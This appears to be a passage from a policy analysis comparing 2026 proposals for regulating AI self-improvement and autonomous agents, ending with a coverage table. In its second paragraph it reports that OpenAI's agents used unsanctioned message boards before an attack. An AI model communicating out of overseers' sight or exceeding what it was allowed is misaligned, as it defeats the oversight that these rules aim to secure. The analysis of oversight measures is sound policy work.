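In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would apply to closed deployments before anything goes wrong. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Governments could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

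The 60-day wait would directly restrict the deepest kind of self-modification, in which an AI system helps design its successor. It would also give evaluators time, though perhaps not enough, to find problems that a short test misses. OpenAI's agents were using unsanctioned message boards about two months before the July attack. The wait helps only if someone is looking for such behaviour, which is presumably why the plan also puts evaluators inside the laboratories.

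Microsoft's framework, which company president Brad Smith presented in December, bases limits on how autonomously AI systems work instead of on time. Research that people direct with help from AI could continue much as it does now. Safeguards would become stricter as AI systems did more of the work themselves, to prevent successive rounds of self-improvement without meaningful human oversight. Legislators would also authorise increasingly strong measures in advance, from demands for information and testing to restrictions on computing power. The most advanced models would have to pass government testing before release.

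Unlike Amodei's plan, the framework covers ordinary agents in some detail. It recommends an identity and owner for every agent, an external brake for the riskiest systems, controls outside the model, and records that others can verify. Suppliers of large-scale computing would have to identify their customers. That might catch someone renting hardware for a large group of agents, but not an agent running on a private laptop.

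These proposals would be hard to apply without a way to measure autonomy. A developer could describe an AI's research as human-directed because a person approved each step, even if that person didn't understand it. A fixed wait is easier to check, but it requires a definition of a "much stronger" model, and a company might stay below that threshold by releasing several small improvements.

Others have made broader demands. In September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect and two other organisations published *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement. In November, two groups that advise the European Commission published a joint statement, Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they want the pace of development and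 deployment to depend on the danger, and they want stronger testing and oversight for deployments that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. It would be useful for the law on self-modification to take reversibility into account, since some changes are much harder to undo than others.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The charge deserves attention because both proposals come from companies that would help work out the details and could afford to comply. The rules could still reduce risk even if they serve these companies, and the charge is stronger against some measures than others.

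The wait would apply to developers with models strong enough to help build better ones, including Anthropic. It could still protect Anthropic's position if competitors trailing it also had to wait. Requiring an identity for every agent would burden hobbyists and small firms as well as laboratories. Microsoft sells an identity service for agents, so it could profit from the requirement. Barring companies that sell credentials from deciding who needs them would partly address that concern.

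### What is covered now

In the table, "regulated" means existing law applies to the activity generally and someone can usually enforce it against a known party. "Partly covered" means the law applies to only some agents or some consequences, and "uncovered" means no rule discussed here restricts the activity itself. The proposals would mainly change the first column, except for Microsoft's identity requirement, which would affect all three columns.

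| Activity | Walled garden | Shared-rules environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting for a task | **Partly covered.** Companies answer for harm to outsiders, but the EU exempts research before release | **Regulated.** Contract, consumer, competition and data protection law apply to identifiable members | **Partly covered.** The same laws apply, but victims may not find the owner |
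| Fraternising | **Uncovered.** A developer may have to report a serious incident that results | **Partly covered.** The members' contract can restrict it, and the law covers what agents disclose | **Partly covered.** The law covers illegal posts and published personal data, but not private chat |
| Self-modification | **Partly covered.** High-risk systems and medical devices may need a new assessment, and California requires the largest developers to address internal risks | **Partly covered.** The same product rules apply, and a contract can require members to announce changes | **Uncovered.** Owners of ordinary personal agents may let them change their notes, instructions and skills |
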